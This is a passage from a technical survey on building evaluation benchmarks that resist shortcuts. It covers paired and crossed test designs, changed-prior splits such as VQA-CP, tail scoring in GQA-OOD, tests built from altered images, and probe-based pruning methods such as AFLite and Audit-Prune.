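- With new premises and the old hypotheses, it scored 15.4%. The giveaway words were still there, but the labels had changed, so the model's habits misled it.
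- With new hypotheses and the old premises, it scored 53.2%. The workers writing the new hypotheses had evidently fallen into some of the same habits as the original ones.

A builder who suspects a shortcut in one part of the input should therefore leave that part alone and edit the other.

Editing can also leave new traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing that a review is revised doesn't directly reveal its label, but it does mean that the unedited words tend to suggest the wrong one. For example, if most original horror reviews are negative, most revised ones are positive. When the word-based classifier trained only on revised reviews, it scored 91% on revised reviews and 58% on originals. It may have learned a pattern like this, though editors' favourite words could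 also explain the gap. For sentence pairs, the researchers found little or no trace that their models could use.

Another criticism, made by Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, is that minimal edits lead to simplistic changes. They use a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, aiming to produce better training data. In a test set, freer rewriting makes the examples more varied but also makes it harder to know which difference a model responded to.

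### Crossing claims with evidence

When two test items share a question but have different answers, a model that sees only the question can't get both right. Crossing two questions with two cases also prevents a model that sees only the case from getting every item right. Schuster, Shah and colleagues used this crossed design in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) for FEVER, a dataset for deciding whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim. The people who wrote FEVER's false claims had often just negated true ones, so a model could guess the label from phrases such as "did not" and "failed to". With the third label ("not enough information") left out, a model that saw only the claim scored 79%, against 92% for one that also saw the evidence, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020).

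For each original claim and passage, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second passage that contradicted the first two. One example concerns the actor Tim Roth:

| | Passage calls Roth English | Passage calls Roth American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Roth is an English actor | supports | refutes |
| Claim: Roth is an American actor | refutes | supports |

Every claim now occurs once with each label, and so does every passage. A model that sees only the claim or only the passage therefore scores exactly 50%. On the newly written pairs, three models trained on FEVER scored 56–59%, compared with 81–86% on FEVER's own examples.

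The drop probably overstates how much the models relied on giveaway phrases. Schuster and colleagues started from examples that one of the three models had answered correctly, and some of those answers would have depended on phrases that now mislead it. The new passages are also often false, such as one in which Aristotle never visits Athens, so a model may answer wrongly because it uses facts it learned earlier instead of the passage. But when they reduced the influence of giveaway phrases in training, two models gained a little over three points, so the phrases explain at least part of the drop.

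The design allows a shortcut that uses both the claim and the passage. Of the 239 starting examples, 140 were refutations. A model that could recognise the newly written sentences could answer "refutes" whenever claim and passage were both old or both new, and "supports" otherwise. It would be right 58.6% of the time without comparing the content of the claim and passage. Nobody has shown that a model did this, but neither partial-input baseline would detect it.

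Real events can provide less artificial pairs. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019 and false afterwards. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a successor, VitaminC, which addresses the problem that Wikipedia changes over time. VitaminC pairs similarly worded passages, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it.

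### Paired images and videos

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same crossed design to photographs. Each item has two images and two questions, and the correct answer changes whenever either the image or the question changes. To reduce the labour that VQA v2 had required, *NaturalBench* used the image-matching models CLIP and BLIP-2 to find pairs of captioned photographs that those models confused, and ChatGPT to write questions with different answers for the two photographs. Two people then had to agree on every answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question.

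| | Single answers | Same question, both images | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

The newest models in the table date from 2025, so it gives little information about current ones. Without images, GPT-3.5 still scored at chance even after training on half of the test.

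The formula for pair accuracy gives a W of only about 1% for GPT-4o, so it got exactly one image right in roughly a third of pairs. On a two-answer question, that means it gave both images the same answer. To check whether it could see the difference, the builders compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. When they forced it to answer differently for the two images, it got 94.0% of pairs right, up from 65.0% in that experiment. Forcing makes the task easier, because guessing then succeeds half the time instead of a quarter, and it gives the model information that no user would. Still, most of GPT-4o's failures seem to have come from a strong preference for one answer rather than an inability to tell the images apart.

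Video tests use pairs to stop models from answering from a single frame. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) names TimeBlind and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) as tests in which two nearly identical videos have different answers, so that static appearance isn't enough. MVP has 55,000 questions about physical events. Its main score counts a pair only if both answers are right, according to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). On this score, *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports 40.2% for the best model at the time, 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing. By the formula, that model could have scored at most 70.1% if each question had counted separately, which is higher but still far below people.

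### All-or-nothing scoring

Wrong labels also lower scores more when a model must answer several questions correctly to get credit. In the symmetric FEVER set, two people who rechecked a sample agreed with 94% of the labels. If the other 6% are wrong and the errors are spread at random, a perfect model scores 94% on single examples, 88% on pairs and 78% on groups of four. Builders of paired tests therefore have to check labels more carefully than they would for an ordinary test. They should also treat each pair or group as a cluster when they calculate error bars.

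*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of scoring further. Its test has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. A model answers every question six times. The researchers use these attempts to calculate the chance that four attempts at each question in a family, 16 in all, would all be correct.

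The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on whole families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between them grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. If every attempt failed independently, the family scores would be about 70% and 23%. The actual scores are higher because a model tends to get a particular question right every time or wrong every time.

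Failing one question is much weaker evidence about the other three in its family. For the 12 best models, the family score is only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would be if the four questions were unrelated. Most failed families have only one wrong answer. The family score is useful to someone who needs a model to be right every time, but it mostly magnifies differences that already show up in the scores on individual questions.

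It also doesn't test for guessing the way matched pairs do. A variant may have the same answer as the original, so a model that always gives the usual answer could pass some families. Kelly and colleagues did find some signs of such guessing. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail.

The questions are not a representative sample of easy questions, because each was included only if at least one of a panel of models failed on it. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the questions were finished, which reduces the unfairness to particular models but does not make the questions typical. Checking the questions also took a lot of work. Of 315 candidate families, the researchers dropped 64 because too many people got the original question wrong, and another 115 because of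 ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

People answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not test them on the variants. If people were equally accurate on all four questions in a family and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four right in only 68% of families, even with one attempt at each question. The best models' family scores of 80–92% may therefore be higher than an unaided person's.

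## Test sets that change or isolate the usual answers

Guessing the usual answer adds little to a model's score on a balanced test. In a changed-prior test, the usual answer from training is wrong more often than right, so a model that has learned to answer "red" for apples is tested mostly on green ones. Another approach leaves the answer frequencies unchanged but reports accuracy on rare answers separately.

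### Making the favourite training answer wrong

The matched photographs in VQA v2 weakened the skew in the answers, but the training and test questions still had similar answer frequencies, so learning them still helped. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage by rearranging the existing questions. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from the original VQA and another from VQA v2:

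1. Merge the training and validation questions. (The answers to the official test questions are not public.)
2. Group the questions that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into another group.
3. Put one group into the test set. Then find the unassigned group that covers the most words still missing from the training set, counting the words in the test groups' openings and answers, and put it into the training set. Repeat.
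4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the questions, and put the remaining groups into the training set.

Step 3 is a greedy method for making sure that the training set covers the test set's vocabulary. In the version made from VQA v2, the training questions contain 99% of the words in the test questions. But no group is in both sets, so the rearrangement does more than change how often each answer appears. In the version made from the original VQA, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Since no "What sport" question in the training set has the answer "skiing", a model can learn about skiing only from questions that begin differently.

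All the models that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues tried lost more than 20 points:

| Who or what answers | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Model without the image | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Similar model with the image | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Neural module network | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| SAN (stacked attention network) | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 |

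The guesser in the first row should score zero on VQA-CP, and gets 8.8 only because of partial credit on questions where the annotators disagreed. On yes/no questions, MCB's score fell from 77.9 to 41.0. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so a score of 41.0 suggests that MCB was following the training frequencies. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, its score fell less, from 51.8 to 40.6.

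The formula for a model that guesses when unsure gives a rough estimate of how much of MCB's overall drop comes from failed guesses. If MCB worked out a share k of the answers and otherwise answered like the blind model, its VQA v2 score implies that k is about 29%. With the same k, it would have scored 40.6 on VQA-CP, so failed guesses account for about 19 of the 23 points it lost. The other four points may have been lost because the training set lacked some of the answers to each type of question, which limited what MCB could learn.

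### High scores without looking

VQA-CP became a popular target, and researchers designed many training methods to raise the scores on it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, reviewed these methods and saw an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They made three objections:

- **Known construction.** For a given opening, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and the reverse. Pushing a model away from the usual answer therefore raises its score whether or not it looks at the picture. One method even used the question-type labels from which the builders had made the split.
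- **Tuning on the test.** VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test questions to choose their settings. The test is supposed to represent answer frequencies that nobody knows in advance, and tuning on it defeats that purpose.
- **No ordinary score from the same model.** To check that a method did no harm on ordinary questions, researchers usually trained a second copy on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are much more evenly matched there, so the second copy has little skew to reverse and any harm is hard to see.

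Teney and colleagues then tried deliberately useless methods. They also held out 8,000 training questions to test the same model under the answer frequencies it had learned.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Questions kept aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 37.6 |
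| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary model's second choice | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Model with random-image penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

The inverted guesser uses only the first words of the question and picks an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to that answer's frequency in training. It beat every published method in the comparison on both yes/no and number questions, but failed on the other questions because it had about 1,100 answers to choose from. The next method discards a trained model's top-scoring answer and gives the second-highest instead, which nearly doubled the yes/no score.

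The last row is closer to methods that researchers had proposed seriously. During training, Teney and colleagues also showed the model questions with randomly chosen pictures, and penalised it for giving the correct answer a high score. The model reached 55.4, against 52.0 for the best published method in their comparison, but it lost ten points on the questions kept aside. A copy trained on VQA v2 lost less than three points there, from 59.9 to 57.2, so most of the loss would not have shown up in the usual check.

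The published gains follow a similar pattern. The method that scored 52.0 beat the ordinary model in the table by 30 points on yes/no questions and 19 on number questions, but by only three on the other questions. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by the other questions, where a reversed guess is unlikely to succeed, and always testing the same model on some held-out training questions. They thought a weaker penalty might bring a real improvement. That is doubtful from their results, because on the other questions it gained 2.0 points on the test set but lost 2.3 on the held-out set.

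### Models that nobody tuned for the test

The criticisms of VQA-CP apply mostly to methods designed for it. Other models are not built to reverse their guesses, so a large drop in accuracy is still evidence that they rely on the usual answers. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested two such models, ViLBERT and ALBEF. Both are transformers, the type of network used in current language models, and most versions had learned from millions of captioned images before training on the questions.

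Every version lost about 22 points or more between VQA v2 and VQA-CP. ViLBERT fell from 67.0 to 42.9, and the best version of ALBEF from 72.1 to 49.6. These drops are about as large as MCB's, although the models scored much higher than MCB on both tests. Pretraining on 14 million images reduced the drop from 24.8 to 22.5 points for a version of ALBEF that writes its own answers, but increased it from 23.9 to 25.1 points for a version that picks from a fixed list.

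CF-VQA, a method designed to counter language bias, lost only 9.9 points. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues conclude that addressing the bias directly helps more than using a transformer or more pretraining data. The comparison can't establish that, because Teney and colleagues showed that a method made for this kind of test can do well by reversing its guesses.

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues found evidence that does not depend on the reversed split by testing models on datasets other than the ones they had trained on. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" where the correct answer was "1", and a copy trained on a different dataset answered "helmet" when asked what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing for protection. These examples come from a hand inspection of errors, so they do not show how common the problem is. The size of a VQA-CP drop does not show that either, since ordinary use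 rarely reverses the frequencies of a model's training data.

### Scoring rare answers separately

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, wanted to test models on unusual answers without an artificial reversal. Their test, GQA-OOD ("out of distribution"), keeps GQA's training set and sorts the evaluation questions by how rare each answer is for its subject:

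1. Take GQA's narrow groups, such as all questions about the colour of apples, and calculate the normalised entropy of each group's answers: ē = −Σ p log p / log d. Here p is an answer's share and d is the number of different answers. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common and close to 0 if one answer dominates.
2. Keep only the skewed groups, those with ē below 0.9.
3. In each group, put an answer in the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the group's mean count. The other answers form the head.
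4. Report accuracy on the head and on the tail separately.

For the smoothed apple group with 20 red, 10 green and 5 yellow apples, ē is 0.87, so the group qualifies. The mean count is 11.7 and the limit for the tail is 14, so green and yellow are in the tail and red is in the head. A group with two answers qualifies if one of them covers more than about 68% of the questions.

A model that always gives the group's most common answer scores zero on the tail. A model that avoids that answer may do better on the tail but will do worse on the head, and the same model is scored on both. GQA-OOD also divides its validation questions this way, so researchers can tune their methods without using the test set.

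To check that tail accuracy detects reliance on the usual answers, Kervadec and colleagues trained one model in two ways, on GQA's smoothed training questions and on the original, more skewed ones. Standard accuracy hardly distinguished the two versions:

| Validation questions scored | Trained on smoothed answers | Trained on skewed answers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 60.7 | 59.8 | 1.4% |
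| Tail | 45.4 | 41.9 | 7.7% |
| Rarer part of the tail | 33.8 | 29.5 | 12.9% |
| Rarest answers | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.7% |

The relative gap grows partly because the scores are lower. But the gap in points also grows, from 0.9 to 6.3, so tail accuracy shows a difference that is barely visible in overall accuracy.

On the test questions, the best model, LXMERT, scored 57.7% on the head and 49.8% on the tail. A model without the image had a wider gap, scoring 34.8% and 24.0%. Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received a correct list of the objects in each picture. Its accuracy on the validation questions hardly depended on how rare the answers were. They take this as evidence that a model with perfect vision can learn to reason while relying much less on the usual answers.

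Wrong labels may also explain part of the gap, and they do the most damage among rare answers. GQA's answers come from the same object lists that this model received. If a list records a red apple as yellow, the model with the list answers "yellow" and is marked correct, while a model that works from the picture may answer "red" and be marked wrong.

Results on GQA-OOD also support Teney and colleagues' doubts about methods developed on VQA-CP. One of these methods, Learned-Mixin, raised a standard model's VQA-CP score from 40.1 to 52.0. On GQA-OOD, it lowered the same type of model's score from 49.1% to 35.9% on the head and from 42.1% to 32.2% on the tail. Two other methods also lowered both scores. If Learned-Mixin had made the model use the image better, the score should have risen at least on the tail.

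GQA-OOD's drawback is its small test set. Only 2,796 of GQA's 12,578 test questions qualify, and only 1,063 of those are in the tail. At 50% accuracy the standard error on the tail is 1.5 points, so differences of less than about four points can't be reliably detected. LXMERT and a modular network called MMN both score 59.6% on GQA, and Kervadec and colleagues conclude from the tail that MMN struggles more with rare answers. But the two models' tail scores differ by only 1.8 points, or about 19 questions. The validation tail has 17,163 questions and would allow a much finer comparison.

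### When the prior comes from pretraining

Many current models answer test questions without having trained on the benchmark's own training set, so rearranging that set does not change their usual answers. Those answers come from pretraining on so much data that, as Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues remark, it is hard to define what counts as out of distribution for these models. Test builders therefore start from facts that nearly everyone knows and make pictures that contradict them.

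Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, wrote 300 questions for the ViLP test and used image generators to make three pictures for each. One picture fits the expected answer, and the other two require different, unlikely answers. For a question about the shape of a football, one picture shows a ring-shaped ball. A sentence before the question states the usual fact to make the expected answer more tempting. To measure the prior directly, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text, and it gave the expected answer to 92.3% of the questions and never gave either of the unlikely ones.

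Three other tests rely mainly on altered versions of familiar things. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, which includes birds with three legs, logos with an extra stripe, and chessboards with a missing piece. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which has pairs from five areas, including brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan.

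| Test | Models | Usual pictures | Altered pictures | People on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | GPT-4o | 91.0 | 66.2 | 98.3 |
| VLMBias | Average of five | 100 | 17.1 | about 45–96, with limited time |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 | 91.6 | 49.5 | 97.5 |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | not reported |

The usual pictures correspond to the head, and the altered ones to the tail. Scores are not comparable between tests. The VLMBias average includes some unaltered pictures, because its score for optical illusions covers both the original and the modified versions. Counting only the modified illusions lowers the average from 17.1% to 13.2%. The human score on CounterCount comes from the majority vote of 25 people on each picture, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse.

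### Following the prior or failing to see

A low score on altered pictures could also mean that a model sees or counts badly. A high score on the usual pictures doesn't rule this out, because the model could say that a dog has four legs without counting them. Its wrong answers are better evidence of whether it is giving the usual answer. In CounterCount, 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual number. The questions had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would give the usual number in about a third of its errors. In VLMBias, the usual answer made up 75.7% of all answers.

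Poor counting explains some of the rest. On altered pictures in CounterCount, accuracy fell from 69% when the part appeared twice to 20% when it appeared seven or more times. VLMBias asks for the number of lines on a Go board, which are hard to count even without a prior. PriVE-Bench has a similar problem, since GPT-5 got more than a fifth of the ordinary pictures wrong. Its prompts also mention the usual fact, so the results may exaggerate how often models follow it without the reminder.

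On the unlikely answers in ViLP, however, GPT-4o scored higher with the misleading sentence (66.2%) than without it (56.0%). Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence clarified what the question was about. If so, some of the errors without it came from misunderstanding the question, not from the prior. Gemini-1.5-Flash scored higher without the sentence (69.2%) than with it (54.5%).

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find where visual information gets lost. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time, but the complete model was right only 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The information was evidently there, but the model did not use it in its answer. The model was also right on only 65.5% of pictures of four or five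 plain rectangles, so it counted poorly even when there was no usual answer. Larger models may not fail in the same way.

Changes to the picture also affected larger models. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy on VLMBias rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Sun and colleagues found that cropping and enlarging the relevant area helped the two commercial models they tested, but did little for several open models or made them worse.

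Vo and colleagues also tried two newer models on VLMBias. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 17.7%, less than the best of the original five models (20.3%). GPT-5 averaged 30.7%, but its scores ranged from 84.7% on chess pieces to 4.8% on animal legs. In CounterCount, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the usual pictures right and 47.5% of the altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues tested it with reasoning off, so it might do better in normal use. When they turned reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points.

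### Guessing the unusual answer

These tests can have the same weakness as VQA-CP. Every animal in the VLMBias leg task has exactly one extra leg. A model that always answers "one more than usual" would score 100% without counting, just as the inverted guesser did well on VQA-CP without looking at the pictures.

One of Vo and colleagues' experiments suggests how much a model could gain this way. They showed GPT-4.1 a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, and told it the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on the leg task rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. The hint may have made the model count more carefully, but it also made "five" a good guess for any mammal. OpenAI's o4-mini reached only 8.3% with the same help.

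Builders can make such guesses less useful by varying the alterations. CounterCount both adds and removes parts. Models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed but only 22–36% of those with parts added, a difference that a test with only additions would miss. ViLP has two unlikely answers to each question, so knowing that the usual answer is wrong is not enough to find the right one. Mixing in unaltered pictures also helps if the builder reports separate scores for altered and unaltered pictures, because a model that always avoids the usual answer will get the unaltered ones wrong.

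## Removing the questions a probe can answer

To resample answers or reverse their frequencies, a builder has to decide which questions belong together, and any grouping can miss a clue in the wording. *Pruning* leaves the search for clues to a probe, a simple or partial-input model that the builder trains only to find out which questions a shortcut can answer. The builder deletes the questions that the probe answers most easily and repeats the process on the rest:

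1. Split the questions at random, train the probe on one part and let it answer the other.
2. Repeat with new splits until the probe has answered every question without having trained on it, preferably several times. The share of these answers that are right is the question's predictability score.
3. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
4. Retrain the probe on the remaining questions and calculate new scores.
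5. Stop when the remaining questions are hard enough for the probe, or when the test has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

Retraining matters because each deletion changes what the probe can learn. In the earlier example of 100 apple questions, the answer is "red" for 80, "green" for 15 and "yellow" for 5. A probe that sees only the question answers "red" every time, so all 80 red-apple questions get the top score. Deleting them all at once would leave 15 green apples and 5 yellow ones, and always answering "green" would score 75%. A builder who deletes five at a time and stops when the best guess is right 50% of the time keeps 20 red, 15 green and 5 yellow.

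With a probe this simple, pruning gives the same result as capping each answer at half the group. Pruning is more useful when the probe can find patterns that nobody thought to define as a group.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

The best-known version of this loop is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a large test of common sense. The test's questions imitate Winograd schemas, which are matched pairs of sentences with an ambiguous reference. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

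Crowd workers wrote 38,000 such pairs, but pairing did not remove every pattern. In one pair, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can answer both questions by matching the pleasant word to the toy he loved and the unpleasant word to the toy he ignored. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a dataset bias, though a person might well solve the pair the same way.

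After checks by other workers, 53,000 questions remained. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of them, which they then discarded. RoBERTa turned each of the other questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. In every round, 64 linear classifiers, each trained on 10,000 random questions, used the embeddings to predict the answers to the rest. AFLite then deleted up to 500 questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, and stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. It kept 12,282 questions. Retraining the classifiers takes little compute because the embeddings stay fixed.

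Pruning also split some pairs by deleting one question and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the kept questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. The best model in 2019 scored 79.1% on the pruned test, compared with 94% for people, but a later system reached 91.2%. The 2022 paper attributes little of that rise to better common sense. If that is right, the pruned test still contained shortcuts that the linear classifiers had missed.

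### Comparing with random removal

A pruned test is smaller than the original, and if the builder also prunes the training data, models have less to learn from. In a *random-removal control*, the builder deletes the same number of questions at random and repeats the measurement to see how much of a change in scores comes from the size alone.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used this control when they applied AFLite to SNLI, the inference dataset built on photo captions. They describe the aim of pruning as finding a set S, with at least a chosen number of questions, that minimises

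R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i)

where p(i) is the predictability score of question i when the probe trains on other questions in S. R(S) is therefore the probe's expected accuracy on questions it has not seen. Checking every possible S is infeasible, so AFLite deletes the questions with the largest p(i) and recalculates. This is a shortcut in its own right, with no guarantee of finding the best set.

Their strictest version cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. They trained and tested each model on the same version of the data:

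| Who or what labels SNLI examples | Full data | Random removal | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa lost 30 points, and random removal accounts for only four of them. When Le Bras and colleagues instead deleted the most predictable examples in one pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, almost ten points higher than after the full loop. The one-pass version also used a single model instead of many classifiers, so retraining may not account for the whole difference.

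AFLite's probe uses both sentences, and AFLite deletes any example the probe can classify easily, so a large drop in score doesn't show that the deleted examples could be answered by shortcuts. Results on HANS, a separate test in which shared words often suggest the wrong label, are better evidence. On one of its three kinds of example, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random third and 46.3% after training on the third that a milder run of AFLite had kept. Training on the deleted examples had evidently led RoBERTa to rely on overlapping words. On tests of other inference skills, the choice of training data made little difference.

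### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues separate shortcuts from easy questions with a probe that is not given the image or video. Their Iterative Bias Pruning follows AFLite's loop but uses scores from the Test-set Stress-Test described earlier. They also pruned the video test VSI-Bench into VSI-Bench-Debiased, using hand-written filters for each type of question. The filters, which use answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

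The video model LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on questions from the same templates, gave these results:

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-filtered (VSI-Bench-Debiased) | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | not reported | not reported | 14.1–14.7 |
| Random removal at the same rate | not reported | not reported | about 12.4 |

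The lower blind score is unsurprising, since the filters removed the questions that were easiest to guess. The wider gap between the scores with and without the video is more informative, because random removal left it unchanged. The deleted questions still had some value, since the printed scores imply that the model averaged about 64 on them with the video and 56 without it, a gain of nearly nine points.

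The filters may also have made guessing look less effective than it would be on new videos. If they delete dishwashers of average size, those that remain tend to be unusually large or small, so a model that answers with the average does worse, much as it would in a changed-prior test. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new answer priors, but they did not rerun their stress test on the pruned set.

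The difference also widened more for some models than for others. For Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind score on the original test, it rose from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 after random removal. For four of the five models with the lowest blind scores, it changed by less than one point, because models that had not learned the answer frequencies had few points to lose.

Automated pruning did better than chance but worse than the hand-written filters, and it helped only when it removed questions separately within each type. When Brown and colleagues instead ranked all the multiple-choice questions together, and all the numerical ones together, removing 19.5% of the test left the difference at 12.4.

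On MMMU, the set of college exam questions, pruning had no more effect than random removal. Deleting the 100 questions on which the probe had gained most from training raised the difference between another model's scores with and without images from 6.7 to 7.5. A thousand random removals gave differences between 4.6 and 8.8. This fits the finding that the probe learned almost nothing from MMMU, but the evidence is weak because the same model's difference also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

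### Six features of an answer

A probe can also be simple enough to show which clues it uses. Namjoo and colleagues, in *Judging by the cover*, built one for the current version of TruthfulQA, which asks models to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. Their probe never sees the question. It describes each answer by six features:

- the number of negation words, such as "not" and "nothing"
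- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the frequency of hedges, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of words that are different from each other

A logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights, correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Both answers to a question were always in the same fold, so the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

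Namjoo and colleagues judge a test mainly by the probe's AUC, which was 0.715. AUC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't rise just because one label is more common. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the same probe classified 75% of the options correctly, but calling every option wrong would do as well, because three-quarters of them are wrong. Its AUC there was 0.542.

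Their pruning method, Audit-Prune, scores whole pairs by how strongly they reinforce the pattern that the probe has learned. For pair i and feature f, let d(i, f) be the feature's value for the true answer minus its value for the false one, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Let D(f) be the average of these differences over all pairs, and β(f) the probe's weight for the feature. The score is

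b(i) = Σ |β(f)| × |d(i, f)|, summed over the features where d(i, f) and D(f) have the same sign

For example, suppose true answers usually have more negations and more words, and the probe's weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations but fewer words scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A pair whose true answer has fewer negations but one standard deviation more words scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it contributes far less to the shortcut's success.

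Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score and refits the probe, repeating this until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then goes through the deleted pairs, restoring any that don't push the AUC above the limit, and repeats this until no more can be restored. With a limit of 0.53, it kept 476 pairs, including 89 that it had first deleted. The six-feature probe's accuracy on this set, called TruthfulQA-476, is 52.2%.

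The researchers compared three ways of reducing the test to 476 pairs:

| Method | Probe's accuracy | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 52.2% | 0.528 |
| AFLite | 58.1% | 0.603 |
| Random removal | 69.2% | 0.715 |

Refitting mattered here too. When they calculated the scores only once and deleted pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

The comparison with AFLite favours Audit-Prune because it uses the six features that Audit-Prune was designed to neutralise. AFLite worked from embeddings, which contain much more than these features. The 0.528 figure also makes Audit-Prune look slightly better than it is, because the method chose the pairs partly for their low AUC.

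Some of the old pattern survived the pruning. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new pairs that reversed it, with the negations, hedges and greater length in the false answers, and kept 131 after checking them. The six-feature probe got every reversed pair wrong after training on the full TruthfulQA, as expected, but also after training on TruthfulQA-476. The remaining signal is weak, but it still favors the same kind of answer. Richer classifiers benefited more from the pruned data. One built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 45.0% on the reversed pairs after training on TruthfulQA-476, compared with 26.7% after the full set and 24.2% after random sets of the same size.

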